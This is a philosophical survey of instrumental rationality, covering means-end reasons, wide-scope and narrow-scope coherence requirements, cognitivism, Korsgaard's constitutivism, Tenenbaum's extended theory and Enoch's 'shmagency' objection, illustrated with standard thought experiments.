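Raz imagines that he has a reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island today, but that a strike has grounded all flights. He still has a reason to visit her, but none to buy an airline ticket, since the ticket would not help him get there. Bedke's formula gives the same result, because buying the ticket does not raise the probability that he will visit her.

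It is harder to say whether an agent has a reason to take the means when he himself is the obstacle to the end. In Jackson and Pargetter's example, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book. He can't review it without accepting the commission, but if he accepts, he is very unlikely to write the review. Raz holds that someone has no reason to take steps towards something he is certain not to do, even if he could do it. This view seems to excuse Procrastinate from accepting because he is lazy.

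Benjamin Kiesewetter argues that Procrastinate ought both to accept and to write the review, because otherwise it might be that he ought to decline and also ought to accept and write, and he couldn't do both. White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, replies that this defence relies on principles we should not accept without qualification, including that a person must be able to do everything he ought to do.

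On Bedke's theory, Procrastinate can have little reason to accept but a strong reason to accept and then write the review, because the two options have different chances of producing one. Bedke leaves open which options matter when someone is deliberating. An editor choosing a reviewer should allow for Procrastinate's habits, but it would be strange for Procrastinate to treat them as something outside his control, like an airport strike, when he could simply write the review.

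### Choosing between equally good ends

Suppose someone could spend the day at the beach or in the mountains, and both are equally worthwhile. It isn't true that she ought to go to the beach. But if she decides to go there, it seems irrational not to take the necessary means. Way uses this case against the principle that if someone ought to pursue an end, she ought to take the necessary means to it. The principle doesn't apply here because she could just as well go to the mountains.

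Raz can say more, because his principle requires only an undefeated reason. He describes a choice between three films, of which A and B are equally good and C is a little worse. There is a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy one for B, but no reason to buy both, and no reason to buy one for C. Deciding on A need not change any of this, but buying a ticket for A does, because A is then the better choice. If he decided on A but bought a ticket for B by mistake, he would have a reason to change his mind and see B. So some of the difference a decision seems to make may come from what people do to carry it out.

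Raz accepts that this account is incomplete. A man who might have taken up playing Beethoven's piano sonatas took up stamp collecting instead, and now a rare stamp is for sale. Buying it has a point for him that it would not have had if he had chosen the piano. Raz explains that there was already a conditional reason to buy such stamps if one collects them, and the man met the condition by taking up the hobby. But this works only if the goal is worth pursuing, so a would-be murderer cannot acquire a reason to buy poison in the same way.

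In *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Brunero says that Scanlon and Chang also think intentions can make a difference when the reasons leave several options open, and he argues that the bootstrapping objection applies to their view too. Leo's razor was so implausible because it implied that someone could gain a reason by choosing something worthless. Raz's collector does gain a reason by making a choice, but he could not have gained one that way, so this seems an acceptable concession.

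The transmission of reasons from ends to means cannot explain what is wrong when someone has an end he knows he should not pursue and fails to take the means to it, because such an end gives him no reason to take the means. Raz considers this a failure to function properly as an agent, an explanation that belongs to the dispute about coherence.

### Counting sand

Suppose Sia's only goal is to count the sand on her beach, and counting it is worthless. Nobody needs the number, and she wouldn't enjoy the counting. Money would let her buy lamps and hire helpers, which might raise her chance of finishing from 0.01 to 0.99. On Bedke's formula, getting the money inherits a weight of 0 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 0 from her goal. Her goal therefore gives her no normative reason to get the money, however useful it would be for counting.

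Sia might still have other reasons to get money, since she, like Annabel, can have reasons that do not depend on her goals. For example, the money might feed a hungry child. But that reason would come from the child's need, and would favour spending the money on food rather than lamps. If the count turned out to have a little value after all, she would also have a weak reason to buy the lamps. A Humean would say that she has a reason to buy them whether or not the count has value, because she wants to count the sand.

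None of this makes Sia less likely to buy lamps. Her goal, together with her belief that lamps would help, could still be an explanatory reason for her buying them. Raz thinks that people who have an end normally believe it is worth having, and that this belief explains why they pursue it. If Sia is like this, she mistakenly believes that she has a normative reason. But Raz allows that animals can have ends without being able to adopt them for reasons, and that they can consider alternatives, fail and try again. Perhaps Sia could pursue her count in the same way, without any view about whether it was worth pursuing.

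## The view that instrumental rationality is coherence

If Sia's count is worthless, it gives her no normative reason to buy lamps. But suppose she intends to finish the count, believes she will finish only if she now forms the intention to buy lamps, and doesn't form that intention. Something still seems wrong, though she isn't neglecting any reason to buy them. According to the coherence view, the problem is that her attitudes don't fit together, and we can see this without asking whether sand is worth counting.

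Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* contrasts assessments of coherence with assessments of how well someone responds to normative reasons. If a man intends to go to medical school, believes that he must take the entrance exam to do so, and does not intend to take it, anyone who knows these three facts can tell that he is irrational. To judge whether medical school is a sensible plan for him, they would also have to know what information he has about the costs, his chances and whether he would enjoy being a doctor.

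If instrumental rationality is coherence, one argument for the Humean theory also fails. It is irrational not to intend the means to one's ends, the argument goes, so anyone who fails to do so is ignoring a reason, and ends must therefore give people reasons. In *Impartial Reason* (1983), Stephen Darwall accepted the premise but rejected the inference. In an example adapted from his book, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible, believes that this would take a cleaver, and does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational, but it doesn't follow that Jo has any reason to use a cleaver.

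### Which attitudes clash

A person can coherently intend an end without intending everything she believes necessary for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dentist who intends to remove a tooth and believes she cannot do it without causing pain. She need not intend to cause pain, because she may expect to get the tooth out whether or not she intends the pain. She does have to intend to use her instruments, since she won't remove the tooth unless she intends to use them. A new doctoral student knows she will one day have to submit final paperwork, but she need not intend to do so yet if she trusts herself to form the intention when the time comes.

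The belief must therefore be that one will achieve the end only if one intends the means now. Few people are in this position at any given moment, and Raz notes that opportunities for instrumental incoherence may be very rare.

Someone can also meet the requirement and still be incoherent overall. Suppose a man wants health more than anything else but intends, out of habit, to smoke. He also intends to light a cigarette, because he can't smoke otherwise. These intentions fit together but conflict with what he most wants.

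### Narrow scope and wide scope

Philosophers disagree about how to formulate the requirement. The narrow-scope form is:

If you intend E and believe that you will achieve E only if you intend M, then rationality requires you to intend M.

The wide-scope form is:

Rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe that you will achieve E only if you intend M, you intend M.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let I(E) mean that you intend the end, B that you have the belief about the means, I(M) that you intend the means, and R that rationality requires what is in the brackets after it.

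Narrow scope: (I(E) ∧ B) → R(I(M))

Wide scope: R((I(E) ∧ B) → I(M))

The narrow-scope form requires anyone who has the end and the belief to have a particular intention, whereas the wide-scope form requires only that the end, the belief and the intention fit together. Darwall and others proposed the wide-scope form, and Broome (1999) later gave an influential defence of it in *Normative requirements*.

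Suppose a man intends to poison his aunt and believes that he will succeed only if he now intends to use cyanide. The narrow-scope form then implies that rationality requires him to intend to use cyanide. If people ought to do what rationality requires, he ought to intend to use it, which is the bootstrapping objection again. The example comes from *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity*, where the man merely wants to poison his aunt. On Broome's view, he ought to give her cyanide if he wants to kill her, but the "ought" covers the whole conditional, so it does not follow that he ought to give her cyanide.

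Other requirements work the same way. Suppose the law requires that you have insurance if you drive. If you are driving, it doesn't follow that the law requires you to have insurance, because you could also comply by not driving. To reach the conclusion about cyanide from the wide-scope form, we would need the further principle that whenever something is true, and rationality requires that, if it is true, you do X, rationality requires you to do X. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that most philosophers reject this principle.

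The poisoner can comply with the wide-scope requirement in three ways:

- He can intend to use cyanide.
- He can give up his intention to poison his aunt.
- He can stop believing that he will succeed only if he intends to use cyanide.

He ought to give up the intention, of course, but that is because murder is wrong. The coherence requirement is neutral between the three.

Way describes two proposals that defend the narrow-scope form by weakening the "ought". Schroeder thinks that if you intend the end and believe the means necessary, you ought to take the means in a subjective sense, the sense in which a man who reasonably mistakes petrol for gin ought to drink it. Finlay thinks the "ought" is instrumental and means, very roughly, that you won't achieve the end unless you take the means. In Finlay's sense, it is harmless to tell the poisoner that he ought to use cyanide. But it is hard to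 see how this could explain why he is irrational if he doesn't use it, since the claim is about poison and would be just as true if he knew nothing about it. Way points out that defenders of either proposal must explain why failing to take the means is irrational.

### The symmetry objection

Critics of the wide-scope form object that the three ways of complying are not equally rational. Suppose somebody has taken the rowing boat, so that Ana believes she will reach the island only if she intends to buy a ticket. She doesn't want to pay, so instead of forming that intention, she stops believing that she needs it. Her attitudes now fit together, but this seems a worse way to make them fit than buying a ticket or giving up the trip. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, giving up an end can also seem more like escaping from the requirement than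 complying with it.

The narrow-scope form does treat intending the means as special, since an agent who keeps the end and the belief can comply only by intending the means. But it doesn't explain why giving up the belief is worse than giving up the end, because the requirement stops applying in either case.

Defenders of the wide-scope form, including Broome, Way and Brunero, reply that a rule about which attitudes fit together need not also be a rule about how to change them. Separate rules govern which attitudes people may base on which others, and Ana breaks one of these if she drops a belief merely because she lacks an intention. Such rules seem necessary anyway. In wishful thinking, for example, the wish and the belief may both be unobjectionable, but it is irrational to form the belief because of the wish.

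Kolodny thinks that rational requirements must govern the processes of forming and dropping attitudes, because otherwise they could not guide anyone's reasoning. If he is right, a requirement that permitted Ana's change of belief would be mistaken. Kiesewetter replies that reasons for belief can guide people even though they are reasons to be in a certain state. This seems right. If it is, the symmetry objection shows only that the wide-scope requirement can't be the whole of instrumental rationality.

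### Ends that someone cannot give up

A more serious objection is that the wide-scope form may not avoid bootstrapping. Kieran Setiya considers people who can't change their ends or their beliefs about the means. If the poisoner is one of them, he can comply with the requirement only by intending to use cyanide. So if he ought to comply, and people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, he ought to intend to use cyanide.

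Raz's version of the objection relies on his view that people have a reason to do whatever would bring them into line with the reasons that apply to them. Intending to use cyanide would make the poisoner coherent. So if he has a reason to be coherent, he has some reason to intend to use cyanide, even though he could give up the murder instead. This version doesn't depend on any psychological incapacity.

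Raz's argument is not very damaging. Philosophers who deny that the president has any reason to cure his headache with a missile can reject the principle Raz uses. Those who think he has a reason too weak to be worth mentioning can say that the poisoner does too, as Schroeder has pointed out. Setiya's argument is harder to answer because it relies only on the more plausible principle about necessary means, although Broome rejects that principle too.

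Michael Bratman has a different answer to Setiya. He thinks that people have a reason to be coherent because they have a reason to govern themselves, and someone who is instrumentally incoherent fails to do so. Someone who can't revise an end can't govern himself in that part of his life, so he has no such reason to be coherent there. Brunero objects that the poisoner might not know that he can't change his mind. If he reflected carefully and then decided to use cyanide, he would seem to be governing himself. On Bratman's view he would then have a reason to be coherent, and so a reason to intend to use the poison.

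### Whether there is a reason to be coherent

These difficulties all depend on the assumption that people have a reason to be coherent. Kolodny challenged it in "Why Be Rational?" (2005) by asking what the reason could be. If coherent people generally do better, that might be a reason to have a coherent disposition, but it would not follow that there is a reason to be coherent on every occasion. The disposition may not even help people do what they have reason to do, since they can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude, as the poisoner would if he bought the cyanide. It is also unclear what form a reason to be coherent could take, since it would have to apply to beliefs and intentions at once, but reasons for belief bear on what is true, while reasons for action bear on what is worth doing or would satisfy a desire.

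Broome, who did much to advance the wide-scope requirement, later reported that he could find no satisfactory argument that people have reason to do what rationality requires.

Kolodny still has to explain why people feel pressure to be coherent. According to his Transparency Account, the pressure comes from their own beliefs about their reasons. When a friend tells Ana that she is being irrational, he is pointing out that, given what she believes, she has a reason to change some attitude. Ana may be wrong about her reasons, so this one may be only apparent.

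The account has trouble with people who become coherent against their better judgment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a woman knows she ought to give up her intention to kill her boss. Instead, she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for killing him. She has not done what she thinks she has reason to do, but she seems to have satisfied some requirement that she was violating before. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* also argues that the Transparency Account fails, and proposes to give rationality a genuine normative role. In *Vindicating the normativity of rationality*, Southwood (2008) thinks that the challenge to find an independent justification for obeying rational requirements rests on a mistake. He compares it to the question "Why be moral?", which H. A. Prichard thought people were mistaken to try to answer. Failing to find such a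 justification shouldn't make people doubt that rational requirements are normative.

Other philosophers try to explain the irrationality by ordinary reasons, without any special reason to be coherent. Kolodny does this in "The Myth of Practical Consistency" (2008), as does Kiesewetter in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017). They think an incoherent person always has something else wrong with her attitudes. The poisoner, for example, ought not to intend to kill his aunt. According to a review of the book in *Mind*, Kiesewetter also finds it unclear what a rational requirement could be if people can lack a reason to comply with it.

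The difficult cases for this approach are those in which every attitude is permissible. Suppose a woman may go to either the beach or the mountains. She intends to go to the beach and correctly believes that she will get there only if she now intends to catch a bus, but she doesn't intend to catch it. Her intention to go to the beach, her belief, and her lack of an intention to catch the bus are each permissible, and only the combination is irrational.

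The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an argument that might cover such cases. As long as the woman doesn't intend to catch the bus, she ought to believe that she won't reach the beach. Her intention to go there is then pointless, so she has no reason to have it. If there is also some reason not to have it, she would do better to have neither intention. Kiesewetter and Way suggest that the reason not to have it might be that an intention takes attention and effort. People monitor their progress towards what they intend and stay ready to take steps towards it, which is a waste if they will never carry it out.

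One weakness of the argument is its assumption that the woman ought to know that she doesn't intend to catch the bus. It also doesn't explain why any way of becoming coherent satisfies a requirement. Suppose she ought to go to the beach after all, because she has promised to meet someone there. If she gives up the trip, she fails to do what she ought, but she is no longer incoherent. The explanation also seems too mild, since someone who intends an end and does nothing about it may be wasting very little.

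Raz thinks incoherence is a sign that someone is not functioning well as an agent, much as blurred vision is a sign that someone's eyes are not working well. Functioning well is generally useful, but it need not be every time. If a man can't give up his intention to kill his boss, there is nothing good about his carrying it out efficiently. Critics reply that we not only evaluate incoherent people in this way but also advise them to change something, and that these people feel some pressure to do so.

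In *Instrumental Rationality* (2020), Brunero explains what is wrong with incoherence by appealing to the conditions under which attitudes succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the person carries it out. Suppose the poisoner intends to kill his aunt and believes he will succeed only if he intends to use cyanide, but he does not intend to use it. Then either his belief is false or his intention to kill her will fail. Kiesewetter and Worsnip doubt that this approach can explain all kinds of incoherence, such as intending not to do what one believes one ought to do. But it works well for means and ends, because it identifies a defect in the poisoner's attitudes by his own standards without implying that he has a reason to repair it by intending to use cyanide.

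A Humean may welcome such an explanation. If everyone ought to be coherent whatever they want, then at least one thing people ought to do appears not to depend on their desires. Way notes that a Humean could look for a desire that all rational agents share, or for a range of desires of which every rational agent has at least one, but it would take a lot of argument to show that either exists. The Humean can avoid the problem by agreeing that incoherence is a defect but denying that people always have a reason to avoid it.

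### Coherence as a matter of belief

Cognitivists about instrumental reason think that the requirement to intend the means comes from requirements on belief. In Setiya's version, intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, at least roughly. Suppose again that Ana intends to reach the island, the rowing boat is gone, and she doesn't intend to buy a ticket. Her beliefs include these two:

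1. I will reach the island.
2. I will reach the island only if I intend to buy a ticket.

It follows that she intends to buy a ticket. For her beliefs to be coherent, she must either accept this conclusion or give up one of the two beliefs. If she gives up the first, she no longer intends to reach the island, and if she gives up the second, she no longer believes that she needs to intend to buy a ticket.

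This explanation has a gap because Ana might accept the conclusion when it is false. Her beliefs would then be coherent, but she still would not intend to buy a ticket. Setiya answers that it is irrational for her to have this false belief about her own intentions. But false beliefs usually aren't incoherent, and critics ask why this one would be. Bratman also denies that intending always involves believing that one will succeed. A cyclist may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home but not believe that he will, because he knows he tends to ride on autopilot. He would still be incoherent if he did not intend the necessary means.

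R. Jay Wallace's version requires less confidence, because he holds that intending something involves believing only that it is possible. If Ana believes that she can't reach the island unless she intends to buy a ticket, and knows that she doesn't intend to buy one, she should conclude that reaching it is impossible. But her intention to reach it involves believing that it is possible, so her beliefs conflict. This works for the cyclist, but it fails if Ana hasn't noticed that she never formed the intention to buy a ticket. Wallace thinks that it would be irrational for her not to notice. His version also doesn't explain why a man is incoherent if he intends to go to tonight's game and also intends not to go, since he can consistently believe that he might go and might not.

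In a still weaker version, intending something involves only not believing that one will fail to do it. If Ana is always aware of what she doesn't intend, she has excellent evidence that she doesn't intend to buy a ticket. By the usual rules for revising beliefs, she should then conclude that she won't reach the island, and give up the trip. But it would be just as rational to buy the ticket. This case seems to support Brunero's view that cognitivists miss a distinctively practical mistake, because Ana needs to decide whether to buy the ticket rather than discover whether she will.

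### Desires instead of intentions

Michael Smith also thinks that instrumental rationality is coherence, but for him it is coherence between what someone desires for its own sake and her beliefs about means. Many of these beliefs have nothing to do with actions. For example, suppose a farmer wants a good harvest for its own sake and believes that rain would bring one. She would be instrumentally irrational if she had no desire for rain, even though she can't make it rain. Smith concludes that instrumental rationality is connected only indirectly with intention, and has no special connection with reasoning.

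People can have conflicting desires without being irrational, so Smith's requirement can't be that they take the means to everything they desire. The writer who also wants to see a film might coherently want the means to both and still have to choose between them.

Smith's version suits the weak definition of an agent better than the standard version does. A goal-directed agent may never settle on a plan the way people do when they form intentions. If it has no intentions, it can't violate a requirement about them, though its desires might still fail to fit its beliefs about means.

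### What coherence leaves open

The standard requirement covers only means that the agent believes necessary. If you intend to go to Alaska and believe that you could fly or go by sea, you can lack the intention to fly without being incoherent. If Ana still has the rowing boat and decides to row, her attitudes satisfy the requirement, although rowing has an expected utility 3 lower than taking the ferry. If she is irrational, she violates some further standard, such as expected utility theory. Smith and Ralph Wedgwood think the focus on intentions and necessary means is too narrow, and Sergio Tenenbaum has developed a theory about intentional actions instead.

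Even the standard requirement to intend the means one believes necessary to an intended end is hard to apply when people are not certain of their beliefs. Suppose someone believes he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he is unwilling to do, but thinks there is a very small chance he could make it by bicycle. Carlos Núñez argues that this person can rationally intend to arrive on time without intending to steal the car. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that he may only aim to arrive on time, without intending to. If so, many agents who pursue goals they are unlikely to reach may have aims to which the standard requirement does not apply.

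The wide-scope requirement also permits people to give up their ends, though there may be other objections to dropping a final goal. With the rowing boat gone, Ana can become coherent either by buying a ferry ticket or by deciding that the island isn't worth the fare. An observer who knows only that she intended this morning to reach the island, and that she will keep her attitudes coherent, can't predict whether she will take the ferry or stay home.

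## The view that means-end reasoning makes an agent

Some philosophers think that taking means is part of what it is to have an end, or even to act. On this view, a creature that never took means to ends would not be an agent, even an irrational one. Suppose Ana tells everyone that she intends to reach the island tonight. The rowing boat has gone, and she knows she needs a ferry ticket and has the money for one, but she sits on the quay until the last ferry has left. On the coherence view, she intended to go but failed to intend the means. If taking means is part of having an end, though, an observer could reasonably doubt that she ever intended to go.

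This view is a form of constitutivism, which holds that some standards apply to agents because of what agency is. Christine Korsgaard, one of its leading defenders, compares agency to a house. Houses are for shelter, so a house that lets in the rain is a bad one, and nobody needs a further principle to explain why.

### Kant on willing an end

Korsgaard takes the idea from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do given some end they have, from categorical imperatives, which apply whatever their ends are. He thought hypothetical imperatives were easy to explain. Anyone who wills an end, he claimed, also wills whatever means are indispensable and within his power, so far as reason decisively influences what he does. Lee, in *Kant on the Hypothetical Imperative*, spells out the logical form of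 this sentence, which in symbols is roughly:

R(A) → ((W(A, E) ∧ N(M, E) ∧ P(A, M)) → W(A, M))

Here R(A) means that reason has decisive influence on agent A, W(A, E) that A wills the end E, N(M, E) that M is an indispensable means to E, and P(A, M) that M is in A's power. Without R(A), the sentence would imply that nobody who wills an end could fail to will the means. With it, Kant's claim applies only to people whose reason is in control, which may not include Ana tonight.

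Kant called his claim analytic as far as willing is concerned, meaning that the idea of willing an end already contains the idea of using means. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) explains that to will an end is to set yourself to cause it, and means are the causes available to you. Wanting something doesn't involve setting yourself to cause it. She adds that an attempt at willing can fail to meet the standard that makes it willing, as a leaky house fails to meet the standard for houses. Ana can therefore count as someone who wills to reach the island, but does so defectively.

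Scholars disagree about whom these imperatives bind. On the usual reading, Kant thought everyone must either take the means or give up the end, which is the wide-scope requirement. Schroeder (2005), in *The Hypothetical Imperative?*, argues that for Kant the imperatives bind only people who have the end. Korsgaard accepts something like this for a particular instruction such as "you ought to exercise", which applies only to people who will to be healthy. But she thinks the general principle of taking the means to one's ends applies to all rational beings.

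Korsgaard also thinks Kant was wrong to suppose that the instruction to take the means gets its force from a desire for the end. Someone with a duty to stay healthy would have an instrumental reason to exercise even if they didn't care about their health. Like Raz, she thinks that if there is no reason to will an end, there is no reason to take the means either.

### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asks why practical reason requires people to take the means to their ends at all, which most philosophers take for granted. Her argument against the Humean answer goes roughly as follows:

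1. A principle can be a norm for an agent only if she is able to violate it.
2. If her ends are just what she desires, we can always redescribe her desires to fit what she did, and then she never violates the instrumental principle.
3. So having an end must involve willing it, which is a commitment that she can fail to carry out.
4. She can commit herself to an end only if she treats it as something there is reason to pursue.

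In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard concludes that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone". She argues that unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends, nothing requires us to take the means to any end.

The demand that it be possible to violate a norm of reasoning is hard to object to. When economists inferred preferences only from choices, expected utility theory became useless as a guide because no choice could violate it.

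Korsgaard illustrates the problem of redescription with Howard, a man in his thirties who will not live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He refuses because he is terrified of needles. We would like to call him irrational, since he wants to live, but a Humean can say that he evidently wants to avoid needles more, so refusing is an excellent means to his strongest end.

This argument works against a Humean who infers Howard's desires from this one choice alone, but few Humeans need to do that. If desires are dispositions, there is other evidence of what he wants. Perhaps he pays into a pension, has given up smoking, and weeps when he thinks of leaving his children. A Humean can then say that he wants to live more than he wants to avoid needles, and that panic kept him from acting on that preference. A disposition can fail to show itself, as Janet's desire for a mango did.

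Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, gives a better reason to think that the principle applies to what people will and not to what they merely desire. It isn't irrational to want something, even very much, and not take the means to it. The principle seems to apply only once someone has settled on an end. This supports Korsgaard's claim about commitment even if Humeans can explain what is wrong with Howard.

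### Commitment without approval

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people can commit themselves to an end only if they see a reason to pursue it. Wallace imagines deciding, in a spiteful mood, to burn all his roommate's books. He does not think this is best, and he may not think it is good in any way. He could still fail to carry out the decision, for example by forgetting the cookbooks in the kitchen. So his commitment sets a standard he can fall short of, although he accepts no principle that would justify the commitment.

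Korsgaard replies that someone who sticks to an end despite temptation and weakness needs something to tell herself about why she is doing it. In her view, even a "heroic existentialist", who sees nothing good about an end before choosing it, must at least treat the choice itself as creating a reason. Wallace thinks even this is unnecessary. A man might go out for a bottle of rum while thinking that he shouldn't, find one shop closed and the next out of stock, and drive on to a third. He can tell himself that he has resolved to get some rum, without thinking that this justifies anything.

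Wallace supports his view by comparing choice with belief. It is paradoxical to say "it's raining, but I don't believe it", but not to say "I really ought to work, but I'm going to watch television". The first is paradoxical because believing something commits a person to its truth. If choosing an end were a way of judging it good, the second remark should sound just as strange.

He also partly agrees with Korsgaard. A person who thinks he ought to spend Saturday at the office can hardly plan his week around an intention to stay at home, because he hopes he won't act on it. The book-burner will almost certainly stop if he gets interested in a football match on television. So people may need to approve of an end to pursue it for long, or despite much distraction. But this claim about human psychology is weaker than the claim that nothing can have an end without approving of it.

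Wallace calls skill in pursuing an end one does not endorse "cleverness". Suppose a man sets out to buy rum at midnight, without endorsing that end, and knows the only shop in town that sells it. He is instrumentally rational if he goes there, and he makes a distinctive mistake if he ignores it. If this is a mistake, the requirement to take the means to one's ends applies to him even though he has no principle in favour of his end. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* similarly argues that instrumental norms would exist even if there were no other norms. Korsgaard's argument therefore gives good grounds for distinguishing willing from wanting, but much weaker grounds for thinking that instrumental reason depends on reasons for ends.

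### Why another desire would not help

Perhaps Ana sits on the quay because something is missing from her psychology. A regress argument shows that the whole explanation can't be the one a Humean might suggest, that she lacks a further desire to take the means to her ends.

The argument is modelled on a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, from which a conclusion Z follows, but does not accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs another premise, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end. The Tortoise lacks the disposition to draw conclusions from premises, and adding another premise can't supply it.

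James Dreier applied this to practical reason in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997). Suppose Ana wants to be on the island and believes that buying a ticket would get her there, but this desire and belief together don't move her to buy one. Adding a desire to take the means to her ends would not help. Buying a ticket is a means of satisfying that desire too, but the thought that something is a means to her ends doesn't move her, so she still won't buy one. A further desire to take the means to satisfying that desire would fail in the same way.

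At some point, then, an agent must just be disposed to do what she thinks will get her what she wants. Rationalists use such arguments against Humeans. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay (2023) reports their charge that the norm of taking the means to one's ends cannot itself rest on a desire. Dreier, who is sympathetic to Hume, concludes only that the means-end rule has a special status, because someone who did not accept it could not have reasons at all, whereas someone who rejected morality could still have them.

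The regress is also a problem for some rationalists. Suppose it is a truth about the world that people ought to take the means to their ends. Like the Tortoise, Ana might know this truth, write it down next to her desires, and still not buy a ticket. Korsgaard objects that rationalists cannot explain how the instrumental principle could motivate anyone.

But the argument shows only that an agent must have a disposition, which may be just a fact about how the agent works. The weak definition of a goal-directed agent already includes one. If Sia isn't disposed to do anything she thinks likely to get the sand counted, then counting the sand is not her goal. We can't infer from this whether she ought to buy lamps, or what an agent will do on a single occasion. Ana may miss one ferry through dithering and still have wanted to go. But if she never did anything she thought would get her to any of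 the places she said she was going, it would be hard to say what her goals were.

### What means-end reasoning does in action

G. E. M. Anscombe gave means a central place in action in her book *Intention* (1957). She held that an action is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Her example is a man pumping poisoned water into the tank that supplies a house. He is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping, pumping because he is filling the tank, and filling the tank because he is poisoning the people in the house. Each answer to "why?" redescribes his action in terms of something further he is doing it for, and the series stops at an end he seeks for no further purpose.

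The question "Why?" doesn't apply if the man at the pump was unaware of what he was doing. If his pump makes a clicking noise and someone asks why he is making it, he may say that he hadn't noticed. But "No particular reason" is an answer to the question, so Anscombe can allow that someone may doodle intentionally but for no purpose. Still, she thought there would be no such thing as intentional action if the question never had answers that gave reasons.

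She did not think that the man must have rehearsed these steps in his head. His actions are ordered as means to ends, and an account of his reasoning describes that order. Because the view does not require agents to deliberate, it is easier to accept as a claim about agents generally, although it does rely on a special kind of awareness of what one is doing.

Michael Bratman's theory is about agents who plan. Ana decides in the morning to take the six o'clock ferry to an island. Her plan is partial because it doesn't include how she will get to the harbour, so she has to choose between the bus and her bicycle in time to catch the ferry. The plan also filters her options. When a friend invites her to dinner on the mainland at seven, she doesn't need to consider it unless she reconsiders the trip, because she can't do both. Plans are useful because people have little time to deliberate and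 need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. An agent who could compare the expected utilities of all her possible acts every minute would not need plans, but nobody can do that.

Bratman treats planning as a special kind of agency and does not claim that everything with a purpose is a planner. Other animals can seek food or shelter without planning. His theory explains why human beings find means-end incoherence so disruptive, since a plan is useless if the planner never fills in its later steps. It does not show that a simpler agent must do more than respond to the means immediately available to it.

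### Ends that people pursue over time

Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), applies the requirement to actions rather than intentions. It is rational for someone to write chapter 2 because he is already writing a book, an action that takes months. Such actions have gaps. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, reports Tenenbaum's example of somebody baking a cake, who turns on the oven, checks the cat, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and measures the flour. Checking the cat does nothing for the cake, but she is baking throughout. Tenenbaum argues that irrationality can also be spread over time. If the writer watches television every afternoon, no single afternoon ruins the book, but over the year he fails to write it.

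Tenenbaum's theory has two main principles. A rational agent derives means from the ends she is pursuing, and when she realises that her ends can't all be achieved, she gives up at least one of them. The standard requirement of means-end coherence covers only necessary means, but Tenenbaum holds that an agent is irrational, at the very least, if she knowingly fails to pursue some sufficient means to an end she is pursuing.

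Brunero's first criticism is that people can be instrumentally irrational before they have begun to act. Suppose Brunero decides to swim in a race tomorrow. He knows that he must register online and that registration is about to close, but he doesn't intend to register. He hasn't packed or looked up the route, so he isn't yet pursuing anything. Tenenbaum could reply that swimming in the race is an action with a gap at the start. But if Brunero never does anything towards it, there is no action for the gap to belong to. Brunero suggests counting intentions for the future as well as actions. This change seems modest, but it gives up Tenenbaum's idea that instrumental rationality is a relation between actions.

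Brunero's other criticism is that an agent can pass over the only means she knows to be sufficient for her end without being irrational. Principled Patty, for example, chairs a philosophy department and wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses to do it. Instead she lobbies a committee and writes a detailed request, which might not work.

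Tenenbaum replies that in cases like this, Patty's end is really to try to get a hire, and lobbying is sufficient for trying. Brunero objects that Patty would not describe her end as trying. Redescribing her end this way also weakens the principle about incompatible ends. Suppose the department chair automatically joins the hiring committee once the dean approves a hire. Patty can't both get a hire and stay off the committee, but she can *try* to do both, so the principle would no longer require her to give up one of these ends.

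Brunero then describes Phobic Patty, who could get her logician by walking to the mathematics building and collecting a form, but lobbies the committee instead because she has a phobia of the building. If unwillingness turns Principled Patty's end into an attempt, it does the same to Phobic Patty's end, yet Phobic Patty does seem irrational. Brunero thinks we can tell them apart only by asking whether they have good reasons for refusing the sure means.

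This may be too quick, because Phobic Patty may herself think that her fear is silly. In that case her conduct conflicts with her own judgment, whereas Principled Patty's does not. But if Phobic Patty sees nothing wrong with her fear, Brunero seems to be right that no relation among her ends and actions shows that she is irrational. The two Patties also do the same thing, so someone predicting which forms would reach the dean's desk would need to know what each of them was unwilling to do, but not whether she was right to be unwilling.

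### Why be an agent?

Even if taking the means to one's ends is part of being an agent, David Enoch doubts that this gives anyone a reason to do it. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), he imagines someone who is told that she can't be an agent without a certain aim. She replies that she is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the aim. Playing chess similarly requires trying, at least in some sense, to checkmate the other player, but this gives a person a reason to attack the king only if she has a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks that constitutivists likewise need to show that we have a reason to be agents.

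Constitutivists reply that agency, unlike chess, is not optional. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), Luca Ferrero points out that people exercise their agency in deciding whether to enter or leave any other activity, and even in asking what reason there is to be an agent. So no one can ask Enoch's question from outside agency. Enoch answers that this doesn't help, because if someone could not stop playing chess, it would not follow that she had any reason to win.

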